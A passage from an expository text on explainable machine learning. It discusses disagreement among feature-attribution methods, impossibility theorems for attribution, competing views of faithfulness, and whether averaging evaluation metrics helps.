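Attribution methods can also disagree with each other, giving different explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all considered the raw scores of different methods incomparable. They looked instead at whether the methods chose the same top features, put them in the same order and gave them the same signs.

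Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement among six methods. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants' records with seven features, plain gradients agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed well with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This looks like a real difference in what the methods measure. Picard and colleagues' analysis of linear models produced the same two groups.

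How much the methods disagreed also depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on photographs divided into regions, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 on individual pixels. A pixel has little visible effect on its own, so its exact rank may be largely arbitrary.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. Even if the explanations had agreed, that would not have shown they were right. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree more, which lets developers adjust the amount of agreement.

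Using a metric to choose between conflicting explanations may only replace an arbitrary choice of explanation with an arbitrary choice of metric. Ju and colleagues compared three attribution methods on a classifier of film reviews. Leave-one-out here deletes a word and records the change in the classifier's output. Marg replaces the word with likely alternatives. HEDGE scores groups of words after replacing the rest with blank padding. The table shows how the methods scored on three versions of AOPC, where higher is better.

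| Attribution method | Delete important words | Replace them with likely words | Pad unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

The method that most resembled the test always scored best. Ju and colleagues conclude that such tests measure the similarity between two attribution methods instead of faithfulness, and they advise against using them to compare methods. That goes too far when someone has a specific question. If they want to know what the model would do if a word were removed, the deletion test measures the right thing, and leave-one-out deserves to score best. Still, the results show why researchers should choose a test before they see which one favours their method.

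### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some attribution scores cannot be used to answer certain questions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who wants to know how a model behaves near a particular input. For example, a loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would help, or a developer whether small changes to a watermark affect the output.

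Their theorems apply to attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its average output over the baseline. It is linear, in their sense, if, for a model that is a sum of one-feature functions, it gives each feature the score it would give that feature's function alone.

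Suppose two models each take a single feature $x$, with the input at $x=1$ and the baseline at $x=0$. Model A's output rises in a straight line from 0.3 at the baseline to 0.8 at the input and keeps rising. Model B's output also starts at 0.3, but it climbs to 1.0 at $x=0.6$ and then falls, passing through 0.8 at $x=1$. Completeness requires the score to be $0.8-0.3=0.5$ for both models. Increasing $x$ slightly from 1 raises model A's output and lowers model B's, so a user can't tell from the score whether to increase or decrease $x$ to raise the output.

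The main theorem extends this to models with many features. Suppose a user applies some rule to the attribution scores to decide between two possible behaviours near the input, such as rising and falling. Call the rule's worst-case chance of being right when the model rises its specificity, and its worst-case chance when the model falls its sensitivity. Then

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

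Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule based only on the scores has a better worst-case guarantee than guessing. The theorem applies only if the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user cares about, and the class of models is flexible enough to combine either local behaviour with various piecewise linear shapes elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough.

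The theorems leave a good deal possible:

- Attribution can work for restricted classes of model. For linear models, most methods recover the behaviour correctly.
- Methods that are not complete and linear may do better. The plain gradient reliably detects whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in a feature.
- The scores can still be correct answers to another question. In the example, 0.5 really is the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline.
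- A user can query the model directly. To check whether a feature matters, one can try $n$ random nearby values and see whether the output changes.

For the last approach, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the specificity is 1 and the sensitivity is

$$1-\Bigl(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^n$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest change in output that matters, $\delta$ is the size of the neighbourhood and $L$ limits how steep the model can be. With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The cost rises steeply when several features may change together, and ten features require about 20,000 queries for 90%.

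To test whether trained networks resemble the theorem's worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets. They used attribution scores to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image tests concerned single pixels, and people normally use heat maps to find larger regions, so those results are less worrying than they seem.

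The theorems limit what a user can infer from attribution scores that satisfy completeness and linearity, as those from SHAP and Integrated Gradients do. They don't explain why two such methods disagree, and they don't apply to the metrics that evaluate the methods. Later writers sometimes describe the result too broadly. Sarpong and Commey, for example, summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable.

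### One requirement, several properties or the wrong goal

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a single requirement, but an incomplete one until someone specifies what the explanation claims. A list of words could mean "these were enough for the prediction" or "the prediction depended on these", and the list alone doesn't show which. Once the intended use settles which claim is meant, we can check it against the model. They contrast this with fairness, where people dispute the concept itself, and with cases where imperfect instruments measure the same quantity.

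This fits the credit notices well, but the argument is partly circular. Shanklin and colleagues' scheme admits only metrics that compare a model's outputs on different inputs, so it is unsurprising that these metrics share a standard of accuracy. One could instead call an explanation faithful only if it matches the model's internal steps. Two models with identical outputs on every input may still compute them differently, and the dispute is then about what "faithful" means. Shanklin and colleagues mention this rival view and limit their conclusion to feature attributions and selected lists of features.

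Another view is that "faithfulness" names several separate properties. The low correlations that Tomsett and colleagues found support this view, though noise and side effects of the fillers could also have lowered them. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2024) gives stronger evidence from graph neural networks, which process data made of nodes and connections, such as molecules. Metrics that differed only in how they altered the graph or measured the change in output could rank explanation methods differently. Some popular metrics were unaffected by how many irrelevant parts an explanation included. A lender could exploit such disagreements by choosing a favourable metric and not disclosing its settings.

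In practice, both positions require an evaluator to say which property matters. The idea of a single incomplete requirement is more helpful when a specific use can complete it. For a benchmark with no particular user in mind, it seems more accurate to speak of several properties and report a result for each.

Azzolin and colleagues also argue that faithfulness is "not always a sensible design goal". Their argument rests on a proof about injective networks, which never map two different inputs to the same output. They call an explanation strictly sufficient if no change to the rest of the input affects the output. In an injective network every change affects the output, so a strictly sufficient explanation would have to include everything the network used, which would make it perfectly faithful but uninformative.

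The proof is a good argument against demanding perfect faithfulness, but a weaker one against treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since an explanation that leaves out parts with tiny effects may be both informative and nearly faithful. The proof also does not apply to modular networks, in which one part selects a piece of the graph and another predicts from that piece alone.

*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that the piece of the graph that a modular network selects as its explanation can be unrelated to how the network works out the label, even when the network predicts as well as possible. For example, the selecting part could work out the label itself and signal it by picking one of two irrelevant nodes. The prediction would then depend entirely on the selected node, although the node had nothing to do with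 the original reason for the label. The paper also shows that most faithfulness metrics can miss such unrelated explanations.

### Whether averaging metrics helps

Researchers often average conflicting metrics. Averaging reduces noise because independent errors tend to cancel out, but it doesn't resolve disagreements between metrics that measure different properties, because the result then depends on how each metric is weighted.

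In the three-feature model, subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness gives a combined score where higher is better. With equal weights, the explanation that names $x_1$ scores $0-0.3=-0.3$ and the one that names $x_3$ scores $0.3-0.5=-0.2$, so $x_3$ ranks first. If sufficiency has more than 60% of the weight, $x_1$ ranks first. A user who only needed to know what was enough for the prediction would get the wrong answer from the equal-weight score.

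*DeepFaith* (2025) reformulates six metrics in one framework and presents a proof that a single explanation can be optimal on all of them. That cannot be true of every set of metrics. In the three-feature model, the best order for the deletion curve starts with $x_3$ and the best order for the insertion curve starts with $x_1$ or $x_2$, so no ranking is best on both. The proof must therefore depend on definitions or assumptions that exclude such cases.

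An average can also include metrics that rank worse explanations higher. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) tests metrics on a series of explanations that the experimenters made progressively worse, so the correct order is known. The explanations are curves that show how a feature's effect varies with its value. Of five established metrics, two reliably matched the correct order, one failed on the most important case and two tended to give better scores to worse explanations. Faithfulness correlation put the explanations in the right order 98% of the time. Infidelity did less well when the experimenters shuffled a curve's values, because it mainly tests the sizes of the scores, which shuffling doesn't change.

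The complexity and sparseness metrics gave the wrong result, but they reward simple explanations and were never meant to measure faithfulness. Many benchmarks report them beside faithfulness metrics, so averaging the whole table would reward simplicity at the expense of accuracy. Another weakness of the test is that several of the metrics use scores computed from the same curves that the experimenters degraded, which may have made the damage easier for those metrics to detect.

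Averaging one metric over several settings is easier to defend. Duan and colleagues count how often each attribution method beats each of the others across networks, data sets and deletion orders, then convert the share of wins into log-odds for their leaderboard. A method that wins three quarters of its comparisons has odds of 3 to 1. This helps someone who has to choose a method before knowing which network it will explain.

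Tomsett and colleagues also recommend using several metrics, but to find out why the metrics disagree, so evaluators need to report each result separately. An explanation with good sufficiency and poor comprehensiveness suggests that the model can use other features when the ones named in the explanation are removed. An average of the two scores would hide this.
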